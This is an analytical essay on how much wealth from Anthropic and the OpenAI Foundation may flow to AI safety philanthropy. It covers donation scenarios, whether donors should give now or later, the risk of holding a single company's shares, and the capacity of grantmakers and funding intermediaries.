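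The weak point in Ransohoff's estimate is the OpenAI Foundation, which accounts for well over half of the $370 billion. At 10% a year, the foundation would spend $22 billion annually, but it has approved $1 billion in grants over eight months, a pace of about $1.5 billion a year. Using that pace instead lowers Ransohoff's total from $37 billion to $16.5 billion a year.

TNW points out that Berger's figure of $40 billion a year is essentially Ransohoff's model restated by the head of an organisation that expects to benefit, so it isn't independent support for that model. In the Asterisk debate *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger called 10% "not a crazy assumption" and warned that both inputs depend on the valuations of two volatile companies.

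His opponent in that debate, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, thought the estimate could be radically wrong in either direction. Reich said that wealthy people have tended to give about 1% to 1.5% a year, even after public campaigns to get them to give more. At 1.5%, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce $5.5 billion a year. That rate presumably measures gifts against wealth that people still own, so it fits the Anthropic founders, who own their shares outright, but doesn't quite fit the OpenAI Foundation, whose assets already belong to a charity. Reich argued that the figure could also be higher, because people who expect AI to end material scarcity within 10 or 20 years have good reason to spend before then.

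### The 7% estimate

An estimate from mid-2026 tried to work out the AI safety part directly. It came from the same analysis that put the field's current income at $1.6 billion a year. It divides Anthropic's owners into three groups and guesses how much of each group's stake will go to good AI safety work:

| Owners | Part of the company | Part of that going to AI safety | Result | Value at $83 | Value at $73 |
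|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10% | 17% | 1.7% | $26bn | $22bn |
| Staff | 25% | 14% | 3.5% | $53bn | $46bn |
| Investors | 65% | 5% × 70% | 2.3% | $34bn | $30bn |
| Sum | | | 7.5% | $112bn | $99bn |

The estimator rounded 7.5% down to 7%, which is $105 billion at the listing price and $92 billion at $73. The estimator described the inputs as quick guesses that nobody should defer to. An earlier version from the spring also came to almost $100 billion, at a lower valuation, and in it the estimator acknowledged that another reasonable person's figure was about $40 billion.

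The founders' 10% holds up well. The 17% is harder to judge because it combines guesses about how much of their pledge the founders will fulfill and how much of their giving will go to AI safety. They have pledged 80% of their wealth. If they give all of that, 17% means that about a fifth of their giving goes to AI safety. If they give only half of it, the share would have to be more than two-fifths. The founders have said nothing that supports a particular number.

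The staff figure of 3.5% is the largest of the three, and the prospectus contradicts it. The estimate assumed that employees had pledged 65% of their equity, and it was made before outsiders could check. Employees' pledges and the company's match together come to about 792 million shares, or 4.4% of the company. For 3.5% of the company to reach good AI safety work, four-fifths of those shares would have to go there, leaving one-fifth for all other causes. Staff can give more than they have pledged. But if AI safety gets the same fraction of the pledged and matching shares as the estimate assumed (14/65, or just over a fifth), the staff figure drops to about 0.9%.

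For investors, the estimate assumes that people who fund AI safety own 5% of the investors' shares, or about 3.3% of Anthropic. Forbes estimates Tallinn's stake at 1.15%. The other two-thirds would have to come from the stake that Moskovitz and Tuna transferred to a nonprofit, whose size is not public, and the holdings of lesser-known donors. If Tallinn were the only investor funding AI safety, and 86% of his giving went to AI as in his fund's 2025 round, the investors' figure would be 1% instead of 2.3%.

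These corrections reduce the total from 7.5% of the company to between 3.5% and 4.8%, or $46 billion to $63 billion at $73 a share. That is still about 30 to 40 times what the field expects to receive this year.

People also disagree about what belongs in the total. The estimate counts only money that its maker thinks donors will spend well. One reader objected that the estimate was still too generous, because Anthropic's largest owners are optimistic about getting through the arrival of powerful AI without a pause and will mostly fund inoffensive research of the kind AI companies already do. Another replied that Anthropic's leaders have publicly said it would be good for the world to be able to slow AI development down. A broad definition of AI safety includes inoffensive research, but for someone who thinks only a pause will help, the right percentage may be close to zero.

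### What the donors say they care about

Nobody seems to have published a survey of which causes Anthropic's staff plan to support, so the evidence consists of affiliations, interviews and the guesses of people who hope to receive the money.

Anthropic has ties to effective altruism. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and the Anthropic philosopher Amanda Askell have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. But those who registered were a tiny part of Anthropic's staff, which numbered about 5,300 by September, and the Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement. According to campaign records, employees gave $401,250 in support of four politicians, including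 Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who supports AI safety regulation. Those gifts suggest concern about AI, but they aren't charity.

Effective altruists may also give to the movement's other main causes, global health and animal welfare, instead of AI safety. Both have strong claims on this money. Berger compared the expected $40 billion a year with the American government's 2025 cuts to foreign aid, which were about the same size. In the Associated Press article carried by KSL, the philosopher Peter Singer, whose writings influenced many of these donors, called the expected giving a once-in-a-lifetime chance to make a difference to extreme poverty. Africa Jobs Fund's *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy in Africa* thinks it plausible that 10% of the new money will go to Sub-Saharan Africa, which would nearly double private philanthropy there. The Information expects the windfall to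 reach causes that mainstream foundations overlook, such as shrimp and wild animals. Good Ventures withdrew from both areas in 2024, so donors who care about them may find obvious gaps to fill.

Earlier donors' giving is a rough guide to how much of the new money will go to AI safety. Coefficient Giving committed about a third of its 2025 money to AI safety, and Tallinn's fund gives more than four-fifths to AI. Founders who cite inequality as their main reason for giving will probably give a smaller share than either. Smith writes that Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation are expected to be the two main vehicles for the new philanthropy. Berger told the Asterisk audience that he expects donors to defer to organisations like his well under half the time.

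Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund looks like the least promising source of AI safety funding, because the company does its safety research in-house and intends the fund for other things. Gamboa (2026) reported in *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* that shareholders would have to approve the fund after the listing. The founders' special share makes approval almost certain.

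### Low, middle and high scenarios

How much money reaches AI safety each year will depend largely on share prices, how many pledges the donors keep, how much of the giving goes to AI safety, and how fast the owners pay out. In the scenarios below, the middle column uses the late November share price of $73. The low column halves the value of both companies, and the high column doubles it, as Ransohoff did.

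| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic share price | $36.50 | $73 | $146 |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $95bn | $190bn | $380bn |
| Founders' pledges kept | 35% | 70% | 100% |
| Employees' pledges kept | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| Part of founders' and employees' giving for AI safety | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Part of OpenAI Foundation's giving for AI safety | 3% | 10% | 25% |
| Yearly payout | 1.5% | 5% | 10% |
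| **AI safety money a year from:** | | | |
| Anthropic's founders | $13m | $690m | $7,800m |
| Anthropic's employees and match | $16m | $520m | $4,600m |
| Tallinn's Anthropic stake | $89m | $590m | $2,400m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $43m | $950m | $9,500m |
| Total | $0.16bn | $2.75bn | $24.3bn |

The low figure for founders' pledges comes from the Giving Pledge, which 8 of 22 deceased American signatories fulfilled. The figure for employees is higher because they lose the company's match if they drop a pledge. For the OpenAI Foundation, 3% and 25% come from the two guesses about its first year, $33 million and $250 million out of $1 billion. The estimate for Tallinn assumes that he keeps sending 86% of his giving to AI.

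The low and high payout rates come from people who disagree about how long donors should wait to give. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) reports that MacAskill, formerly of the Future Fund, thinks a large donor might give 5% of a philanthropic budget by the end of 2029, or about 1.5% a year. Carol N argues for 30% to 50% by then, or 9% to 15% a year. The middle rate, 5% a year, is the legal minimum for private foundations, and Berger suspects the OpenAI Foundation will eventually become one.

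In the middle scenario, the new money is $2.75 billion a year, compared with about $1.6 billion now. If existing donors keep giving as they do, the field would have a little over $4 billion a year, about what it would reach in two years if it kept growing 1.6 times a year. The new and existing money overlap slightly because Tallinn and the OpenAI Foundation already give. The table leaves out the Public Benefit Fund and Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake. If the fund paid out 5% a year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, it would add about $310 million a year.

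The high total is 150 times the low one because it multiplies one optimistic guess by another. Changing a single assumption and leaving the others at their middle values gives a better idea of which ones matter:

| Assumption changed | Total at its low value | Total at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payout | $0.8bn | $5.5bn |
| Part going to AI safety | $1.2bn | $5.4bn |
| Share prices of both companies | $1.4bn | $5.5bn |
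| Pledges kept | $2.3bn | $3.1bn |

Broken pledges matter least to these estimates, though they worry many sceptics, partly because the OpenAI Foundation and Tallinn supply more than half of the middle total and neither amount depends on a pledge. If the founders gave nothing, the middle total would still be about $2 billion. A founder who keeps the pledge but waits 20 years would make the forecast almost as wrong as one who breaks it.

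The assumptions also tend to be correlated, so the extremes are more likely than they look. If AI shares crash, donors may well feel poorer and give a smaller fraction of what is left. If the companies double in value because AI is advancing quickly, more donors may decide that safety is urgent.

### The sceptics

*Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), by the philanthropy adviser Geneva Global, argues that the new wave of giving won't be as transformative as people think. It notes that there was similar excitement about the Giving Pledge 15 years ago, then donor-advised funds, then MacKenzie Scott's giving. The warning is fair for philanthropy as a whole, where $40 billion a year would be less than a tenth of what Americans already give. It applies less to AI safety, a field so small that even a disappointing wave could double its funding.

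David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give little or nothing in the early years, often because they are busy. He expects Anthropic's staff to follow through eventually. Pressure from other rich people can also weaken promises to give. Fortune (2026) recounts reports that Thiel, once the best-known early donor to AI safety, encouraged Musk in 2025 to abandon the Giving Pledge, arguing that Gates would pass the money to left-wing nonprofits.

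Even a committed donor can take a long time to give away wealth from AI company shares. Tallinn has funded AI safety for well over a decade. He is contributing $34.1 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, according to Manifund, which is about 0.2% of what his Anthropic stake was worth at the listing.

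## Whether donors should give now or later

If several billion dollars a year are about to reach AI safety groups, a donor who has money today can spend it before the rest arrives, or invest it and spend it afterwards. People who broadly agree about the dangers of AI disagree about which is better, which explains the gap between MacAskill's 5% and Carol N's 30% to 50% by the end of 2029.

### Giving before others do

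Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics early and blogs as jefftk, argued for giving sooner in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (jefftk, 2025). He usually gives away half his income, and he was considering giving from his savings too because he expected Anthropic's staff to start donating soon.

Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor has $200,000. If the donor gives it all now, the charity gets $1.2 million and then $10 million. If the donor splits it evenly, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. The second $100,000 adds 9% to the charity's budget if given this year but only 1% if given next year.

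If the next dollar does half as much good whenever the charity's budget doubles, its value is proportional to 1/F, where F is the year's budget. Once the donor has given everything now, another dollar is worth 1/1.2, or 0.83, this year and 1/10, or 0.10, next year. A dollar kept until next year would have to grow more than eightfold to do as much good.

The value of a dollar may fall more slowly than that. This table shows how much an invested dollar has to grow to match a dollar given now, ignoring the effect of the donor's own gift:

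| Growth in other people's giving | Next dollar loses half its value when the budget doubles | ...when it quadruples | ...when it grows 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The 2.7-fold row roughly matches the rise from AI safety's $1.6 billion in 2026 to about $4 billion a year in the middle scenario. In the spring, the estimator who later put AI safety's share of Anthropic at 7% guessed that doubling the field's spending would roughly halve the value of the next dollar. The first column shows that case.

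Kaufman also argued that charities take time to grow, so money that helps them prepare for larger sums is especially useful. He wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

The idea predates Anthropic. In December 2016, a writer on the GiveWell blog saw some appeal in immediately backing projects that did not suit Good Ventures, partly because Open Philanthropy hoped to find other donors who might fund such projects later. Those donors were slow to arrive, but funding for AI safety still grew enormously, mostly because of Good Ventures.

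A year on, Kaufman's advice looks good for donors who had cash, because AI safety's income may have nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026, far outpacing the growth of any savings account. The advice looks worse for anyone who sold Anthropic shares to follow it, since the price rose almost sixfold between September 2025 and the listing. Few people could have counted on that rise, and most donors could not buy the shares while the company was private.

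### When there is less reason to hurry

Kaufman admitted that the money might not come. Suppose the charity has an even chance of getting the $10 million, and otherwise gets $1 million again. The next dollar is then worth 0.55 on average next year (half of 0.10 plus half of 1), against 0.83 now. Giving now is still better, but an investment that returned 52% would make waiting about as good. Even a small chance that the money doesn't come matters a lot, because a dollar is so valuable if nobody else gives.

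That doubt has shrunk. Kaufman cited a prediction market with a median date of June 2027 for Anthropic's listing, and a possible valuation of $300 billion. The company listed seven months before that date, at about five times that valuation. But most of the shares are still locked up, so charities can't yet be sure of the money.

One commenter on Kaufman's post thought that large funders should already have anticipated the money. If Coefficient Giving and GiveWell expect much more money next year, they can spend more this year until a dollar does about as much good in either year, and a small donor then gains nothing by giving sooner. But the largest funder has not planned that well, as Berger's regret about its slow pace in 2024 shows.

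The new donors may also prefer to fund different work from today's donors. Anthropic's staff probably won't give much to protests or campaigns for a pause in AI development, so those groups' budgets may hardly change, and a dollar would then help them about as much in 2028 as now. The same is true of groups that can't or won't take the new money. Charities can't pass donated shares on to election campaigns, and some think tanks outside the United States don't want to depend on American funders.

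Small donors can make grants that large ones tend to miss, such as $20,000 to an unknown researcher. An adviser in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round thought that Open Philanthropy could easily overlook new organisations that needed less than $250,000, and suggested that small donors find them early and pass them on. Small donors also have little reason to save, since $50,000 will not use up the best opportunities. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill makes the strongest case for waiting, but agrees that the case is much weaker for small donors.

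### The invest-or-spend calculation

The estimate that AI safety will get about 7% of Anthropic came with a calculation of how much money the field's nonprofits need. The calculation assumes that they spend $1.5 billion a year now, that their spending grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, and that donors' investments double every year.

Spending t years from now is 1.5 × 1.6^t billion dollars a year. Money set aside today will have grown by a factor of 2^t by then, so a donor needs to set aside 1.5 × (1.6/2)^t, or 1.5 × 0.8^t, billion dollars now to pay for it. Each year of spending therefore costs 20% less in today's money than the year before. Adding up all future years, treating spending as continuous, gives 1.5 / ln(1.25), or about $6.7 billion.

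If AI safety gets between 3.5% and 4.8% of Anthropic, as the prospectus suggests, it will have $52 billion to $72 billion at the listing price. On this calculation, a small part of that could pay for every AI safety nonprofit forever. The estimator concluded that the field should spend faster now and look for other uses for the rest.

The result depends heavily on the returns, because 1.6 and 2 are close. If investments grow no faster than spending, the sum has no limit, and a donor has to choose an end date:

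| Investments grow each year by | Cost of 5 years | Cost of 10 years | Cost of all future years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $4.5bn | $6.0bn | $6.7bn |
| 1.8 times | $5.7bn | $8.8bn | $12.7bn |
| 1.6 times | $7.5bn | $15bn | no limit |
| 1.3 times | $13bn | $50bn | no limit |
| 1.07 times | $24bn | $205bn | no limit |

The ten-year column mostly gives reason to doubt that the growth rate could last that long. Growing 1.6 times a year for a decade would take the field's spending to $165 billion a year, more than a quarter of what Americans gave to charity in 2025. The conclusion is better supported over five years. Even at a return of 7% a year, the nonprofits would need $24 billion, less than half the lower estimate of what AI safety will get.

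The doubling is an assumption. The estimator also guessed that very good investing might multiply a donor's share of the world's wealth 400 times before AI far surpasses people, citing hedge funds that bet on AI and had lately grown about fivefold a year. One of the best known is Situational Awareness, run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the FTX Future Fund. It reported a 439% return for the first half of 2026 and asked investors for more money by 1 August. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* reports that AI shares fell days later, the banks that had lent to the fund demanded more collateral, and it had to sell nearly all its listed shares to the hedge fund Citadel, just before some of them recovered. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund was still up 88.5% for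 the year to September.

So $1 million invested in January had become about $1.9 million nine months later, which almost meets the assumption. But $1 million invested at the end of June had become $350,000 three months later. Doubling every year is possible for an aggressive investor, but it is a poor basis for a budget. A donor who pays salaries from such an investment can't choose when to sell, and after a quarter like the third one may have to sell at the lowest price.

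### Saving for the intelligence explosion

MacAskill now works at Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of powerful AI. In a conversation with his colleague Tom Davidson, he argues that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems do most AI research and progress speeds up sharply. He thinks investors who take this prospect seriously could plausibly multiply their money 10 to 100 times, because the market has not priced it in. He also thinks money will buy more then, because AI workers could do jobs that organisations now struggle to fill.

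Carol N replies that the other donors hold AI shares too. A donor who gives $1 billion now might supply half of the year's funding. If the donor waits until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that others are waiting to give will have grown to $1 trillion, and the donor will supply about 1%. Organisations also need time to find out what works and earn trust, however much money they have. She also finds it odd to wait until AI is stronger and then give it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, which sounds to her like letting AI take over.

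The point about other donors matters more the faster a dollar's value falls as the field's budget grows. Suppose everyone's shares, and with them the field's budget, grow tenfold. If each doubling of the budget halves the good done by the next dollar, a donor who saved gains nothing. If halving it takes a quadrupling, the saved money does about three times as much good as it would have done now. Saving is therefore better if there will still be good uses for very large sums.

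The two sides also have different goals. A commenter on Carol N's post pointed out that MacAskill expects the futures in which humanity survives to vary enormously in quality, so he cares more about steering towards the best of them than about preventing extinction. A donor who mainly fears extinction has less reason to wait. Another commenter mentioned work that necessarily takes years, such as growing crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions.

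MacAskill and Carol N may be closer in practice than the figures of 5% and 30% to 50% suggest. MacAskill would spend now on anything that lets donors give more, and give better, at the crucial time, and Carol N thinks most good grants today do this. MacAskill worries that his argument fails if giving money away well requires slow real-world learning that AI labour cannot speed up.

### Buying computing power later

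Computing power is the main candidate for spending tens of billions of dollars. Once AI systems can do much of the research on AI safety, a donor could pay to run huge numbers of them without having to find and train people.

The estimator who did the $7 billion calculation guessed that giving $1 billion to nonprofits now does about as much good as lowering the chance of an AI takeover by 0.15 percentage points. Investing the same sum and later spending it on computing power does about as much good as lowering the chance by 0.04 points, or perhaps 0.1 with excellent investing. The estimator would still eventually spend most of the money on computing power, because the nonprofits cannot use it all. The estimator also called these numbers very unstable.

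Donors may find little computing power for sale, because a developer whose AI is speeding up its own research has a strong reason to keep its chips. But several companies have large supplies, and donors need only one of them to sell.

The price of computing power may also rise. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, has written about the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that it might become ten or more times as expensive. If it does, a donor whose money has grown tenfold could buy no more of it than today, although better AI would do more research with the same amount.

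It's also unclear how much safety research depends on computing power. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* reports that safety researchers outside the AI companies mostly don't feel short of it, while those inside say they benefit greatly from having so much. The outside researchers may just not have imagined what they could do with more. But a participant in the forum thread *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut* would give almost nothing to experiments that need a lot of computing power, because AI companies already run many of them and, in this person's view, such experiments don't address the fundamental difficulty of alignment.

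Before holding back billions for computing power, donors could test whether outside researchers can make good use of large amounts of it. They could fund a modest version of *Just Compute*, an EA Forum proposal for a nonprofit that would buy chips and let researchers use them, which would also leave slightly fewer for the frontier developers. A critic asked why one organisation should both run a data centre and judge applications, and why researchers would prefer its credits to cash, but a modest version would still be a useful test.

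### Holding one company's shares

Most of the new money is in the shares of one company, Anthropic. They closed at $81.91 on 24 November and at a record $121.04 on 3 December, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). The shares that employees and the company have promised to charity gained about $31 billion in those nine days, roughly 19 times what AI safety groups receive in a year, and could lose it just as fast.

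Zach Stein-Perlman, who studies how philanthropists should set priorities, argues in *Most Anthropic equity that will ever be used for longtermist philanthropy* that donors should sell their Anthropic shares as soon as they can and reinvest the money. If Anthropic fails, most other AI safety donors will also be poorer, so each remaining dollar will matter more.

For example, suppose a donor-advised fund holds $10 million of Anthropic shares and will spend everything a year from now. By then the shares are equally likely to have gained 80% or lost 80%. Other donors own the same shares, so AI safety will have $4 billion to spend if the price rises and $1 billion if it falls. If the value of the next dollar halves each time total spending doubles, a dollar is worth four times as much if the price falls.

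| | Fund has if shares rise | Fund has if shares fall | Average money | Average value, in good-case dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all the shares | $18m | $2m | $10m | 13m |
| Sell half | $14m | $6m | $10m | 19m |
| Sell all | $10m | $10m | $10m | 25m |

Selling half the shares does not change the average amount of money, but it increases the good the money does by almost 50%. To justify keeping all the shares, the donor would have to expect them to do nearly twice as well as the alternative.

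The factor of four is a guess, and the right number depends on why the shares fall. If they fall because AI turns out to be less powerful than people expected, the danger may also be further off and donations less urgent. If they fall because a less careful competitor overtakes Anthropic, safety work could become more urgent.

A donor who moves from Anthropic into other AI investments keeps much of the risk. When a report that OpenAI was missing its revenue target came out on the evening of 3 December, Anthropic's shares fell 3% overnight and Nvidia's fell nearly 5%. Situational Awareness itself had a large stake in Anthropic. A donor who moves into ordinary shares and bonds instead gives up the high returns that the $7 billion calculation depends on.

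Many owners seem reluctant to sell. While the company was private, Transformer reported that buyers struggled to find employees willing to sell shares, apparently because many staff thought the company was undervalued. Each founder sold only about 1.4% of their shares in the listing. The forum post *Most donors get risk wrong* says that lock-ups explain much of this, but that staff still choose whether to sell in a tender offer, how much to diversify and when to start giving.

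Heavy selling would lower the price. Stein-Perlman got a rough estimate from Anthropic's model Claude that selling 10% of the company over six months would cost about 8%. The shares meant for AI safety are well under 10% of the company, and their owners will have to sell at some point anyway. An employee with a pledge does best to donate the shares and let the charity sell them.

When Anthropic was worth about $60 billion and its staff could not sell their shares freely, Manifold Markets' *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* suggested a way around this restriction. An employee would put $25,000 of shares into a charitable fund, and the company's match would raise the total to $100,000. Another donor, who had cash set aside for charity and wanted a stake in Anthropic, would exchange that cash for the shares, and the training programme MATS would get $100,000 immediately. At the listing price the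 shares would have been worth more than ten times as much, but the gain would still have belonged to charity. Such a swap lets one donor give early while another, who isn't already dependent on Anthropic, takes the risk.

### If powerful AI comes soon

Forecasts that AI will do most AI research within a year or two support both giving now and giving later, because they leave donors who are saving less time to wait and organisations less time to grow.

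Suppose the intelligence explosion begins at the end of 2027. Anthropic's employees would by then have had about seven months to give away all their vested shares, and the founders about six weeks. A group that received its first large grant in November 2027 could hardly hire anyone before the explosion began, so people who expect this timeline have a strong reason to give now whatever they can. Their remaining money would mostly be available for buying computing power, if anyone was selling it. Forethought warns against treating money as useless once human-level AI arrives, but donors can't be sure that their wealth will keep its value or that they will still want to give it away. MacAskill suggests that donors hand control of the money to an independent foundation with fixed rules, in case they change their minds.

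### Tax and the calendar

The 2026 tax changes matter much less than any of this. A top-bracket donor with $4 million of income saves $343,000 in federal tax by giving $1 million of shares in 2026, compared with $370,000 for the same gift in 2025. Because of this drop, Kraschel and York (2025) noted in *Changes to Charitable Giving Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* that taxpayers might give earlier. The difference is less than 3% of the gift, and Anthropic's share price often moves by more than that in a day.

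The first 0.5% of income is excluded from the deduction every year, which favours giving all at once. This donor would lose $100,000 of deductions, worth $35,000, by giving $200,000 a year for five years, but only $20,000, worth $7,000, by giving $1 million in a single year. The donor can make the single gift to a donor-advised fund and still choose the recipients over several years. Donors of modest means can do better by giving every year, since Taft's *Charitable Giving After the OBBBA* describes a new yearly deduction of up to $1,000, or $2,000 for a married couple, for people who don't itemise their deductions.

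Some of Anthropic's newer employees have a better reason to give before the end of December. Many of their restricted stock units depended on the listing, so they have probably had unusually large taxable wages in 2026. Donors can carry unused deductions forward but not back, so a gift in 2027 will not reduce the tax on that income. Because of the lock-up, these employees can give away few shares this year, but they can deduct cash gifts of up to 60% of their income, a limit that Congress has made permanent, according to Journal of Accountancy's *How OBBBA alters charitable deduction strategies for 2025 and 2026*.

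## Whether organisations can use much larger sums

In the middle scenario, AI company wealth would bring AI safety about $2.75 billion a year on top of what it gets now. If one employee costs $400,000 a year, including computing power and an office, the extra money would pay for almost 7,000 more people. MATS trains new researchers in several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. Donors can also spend on chips, buildings and higher pay, but they still need people to choose and run the projects.

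### The shortage of grantmakers

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, thinks choosing what to fund is the bigger problem. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he wrote that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety within several years, but very few people can find and vet projects for them. His colleague Julian Hazell has guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work seriously. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, he said, the money that person would have directed usually stays in an account for another year.

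His figures look plausible next to Coefficient's budget. Manifund counts 43 people who work on grants in Coefficient's AI teams, and expects Coefficient to allocate $1 billion this year. The average grant in Coefficient's public lists is about $3.3 million so far in 2026.

| | 2026 budget | Three times that |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $1bn | $3bn |
| Per person, with 43 staff | $23m | $70m |
| Grants per person, at $3.3m each | 7 | 21 |
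| Staff needed to stay at $23m per person | 43 | 129 |

Coefficient would need 86 more AI grant staff to triple its AI budget at the current workload. Berger planned to hire about 70 people across the whole organisation in 2026. Each investigator's workload is heavier than the table suggests, because some of the 43 current staff only support investigators. The technical safety team had three investigators in late 2025 and made more than 200 grants worth $157 million that year, or over $50 million per investigator.

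Larger grants are the easiest way around the shortage. At $10 million a grant, the same 43 people could give out $3 billion by making seven grants each. Coefficient Giving is already moving in this direction, and says that most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made against catastrophic risks were made this year. But few groups can use $10 million, so this method favours the ones that funders already know.

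The technical safety team's growth is fairly good evidence that a lack of staff had been limiting how much it could grant. The team tripled in size and its yearly grants rose from $46 million to $157 million, and Hazell thought the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. The evidence that quality held up is weaker, because Hazell was judging his own organisation's grants and most of them were too recent to have results.

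The blogger Scott Alexander, who sometimes advises the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was not convinced by Muehlhauser and named five groups he thought could each use another $10 million, including Apollo, METR and MATS. The fund's temporary advisers direct millions to such groups after a month or two of part-time work, so he could not see why Coefficient found it so hard. Muehlhauser suggested that some groups want less of their money from Coefficient, some are waiting for a review that nobody has time to do, and some could use the money well but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. More grantmakers would help only the groups waiting for a review. Coefficient could immediately fund those that fall short of its standard if it lowered the standard.

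Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund until it closed, doubts that evaluators' time is the main limit. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), he argued that the field mostly needs to get better at noticing important things it has overlooked and acting on them. He also thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop this judgement, so his fund relied on people who spent most of their time doing the work themselves.

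### Hiring people who can lead

Coefficient often hires fewer people in a round than it planned to, and in May it extended a deadline because too few people had applied. Alexander had heard from Hazell that grantmakers needed about six years of experience, and complained that advertisements like Muehlhauser's draw thousands of applicants who have no chance. Muehlhauser replied that he had hired several people straight out of university, but could take on only a limited number without more experienced managers to supervise them. Another commenter pointed out that the recent graduates he named had all gone to Harvard or Oxford.

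Berger writes that some experienced candidates could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at an AI company and consider that work about as useful as grantmaking. Coefficient won't match those salaries, but it was considering raising its own and expected to help its grantees do the same. Higher salaries use up money without adding any work, unless nonprofits use them to hire people who would otherwise have done something less useful.

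Funders also hire from one another. Michael Belinsky led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme until July 2026, when he left for the OpenAI Foundation. By November Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor or announced the winners of two calls for proposals that it had planned to decide in the summer. The move gave the OpenAI Foundation an experienced grantmaker without adding one to the field.

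### What happened to groups that grew

MATS grew slowly at first. It began as a student side project with a $250,000 grant in 2019, and it had five fellows and no permanent staff when it ran its first cohort. It now has a few dozen employees and accepts 4% to 7% of applicants. The low acceptance rate suggests it could train more people if it had more mentors, though some of the applicants it rejects would not be good researchers.

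Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, plans to roughly triple its capacity. Coefficient has recommended $68 million for it over three years, more than double what it gave Epoch in the previous four. That is at least 2.7 times as much per year, in line with the planned growth.

BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has raised $71 million. It grew from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to have about 50 within another year. It has also taken over Coefficient's grants for people changing careers, and answers those applications in 12 days on average. This handover is probably the most useful recent division of labour among funders, because a grantmaker who has to give out $23 million a year has little time for a $20,000 request. Nobody can yet tell how many of BlueDot's 1,276 grants went to people who stayed in the field.

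The Survival and Flourishing Fund had more trouble. Its main round in 2026 had two donors for the first time and recommended $63 million, more than twice the top of its estimate. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that administers the fund, admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some applications the evaluators recommended did not go through. Some of the confusion was probably about nine outside organisations that the company consulted on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The company had wrongly said they could veto a grant.

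### Where an employee's money can go

An Anthropic employee with a donor-advised fund can hand the choice of recipients to any of these intermediaries:

| Intermediary | Size | Who chooses the grants | Donors it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $200m from outside donors in 2025, all causes | Its staff, or the donor with their advice | $250,000 a year, but no firm minimum |
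| Longview Philanthropy | Over $75m in 2025, all causes | Its staff, or the donor with their advice | $1m a year for advice, $100,000 for private funds |
| Lightcone Commons | About $45m in its first round | 15 part-time evaluators | Anyone who might give $50,000 or more in the coming round |
| Manifund | $7m from January to October 2026 | Regrantors or the donor | Anyone |
| Transformative AI Fund | About $1m to start | One full-time manager with part-time advisers | Anyone |

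Coefficient advises other donors for free and concentrates on major ones, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Its partnerships team grew from 2 people to 10 in 2025, and Muehlhauser says that some of the dozens of AI safety funders it advises could give billions. Longview began as an adviser to rich donors and still moves most of its money through recommendations. It announced on the EA Forum that donors who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety can also get access to its top grant recommendations and its private Frontier AI Fund. That fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months.

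Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in July 2026, is the most ambitious of the new bodies. It uses a version of Tallinn's S-process that takes applicants and evaluators less time. Each donor decides how much to trust each evaluator. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away, so donors with $10 million and $5 million would pay $200,000 and $100,000 towards a $300,000 project. Without such a rule, each would prefer to wait and let the other pay. The 5% fee comes to at most $2.25 million on a $45 million round. The evaluators' share is 2% of the round, or up to $900,000, which is about $60,000 each. Lightcone Commons expected to make its recommendations around 23 October, but it had published no list of grants by 1 November.

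Manifund takes the opposite approach to Coefficient, with about two staff members and public proposals. Its regrantors decide independently and often publish their reasons, and it can pay within days. The Long-Term Future Fund has also made small grants, more than 820 since 2017, averaging about $43,000 and totalling just under $35 million. It gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, although the field's total income was rising fast.

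Small donors have fewer funds to choose from than a year ago. Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which had been open to the public. Giving What We Can had relied on only Longview's fund and Parikh's for catastrophic risks since 2023, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. EA Funds, which ran Parikh's fund, has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which had published none of its grants by November.

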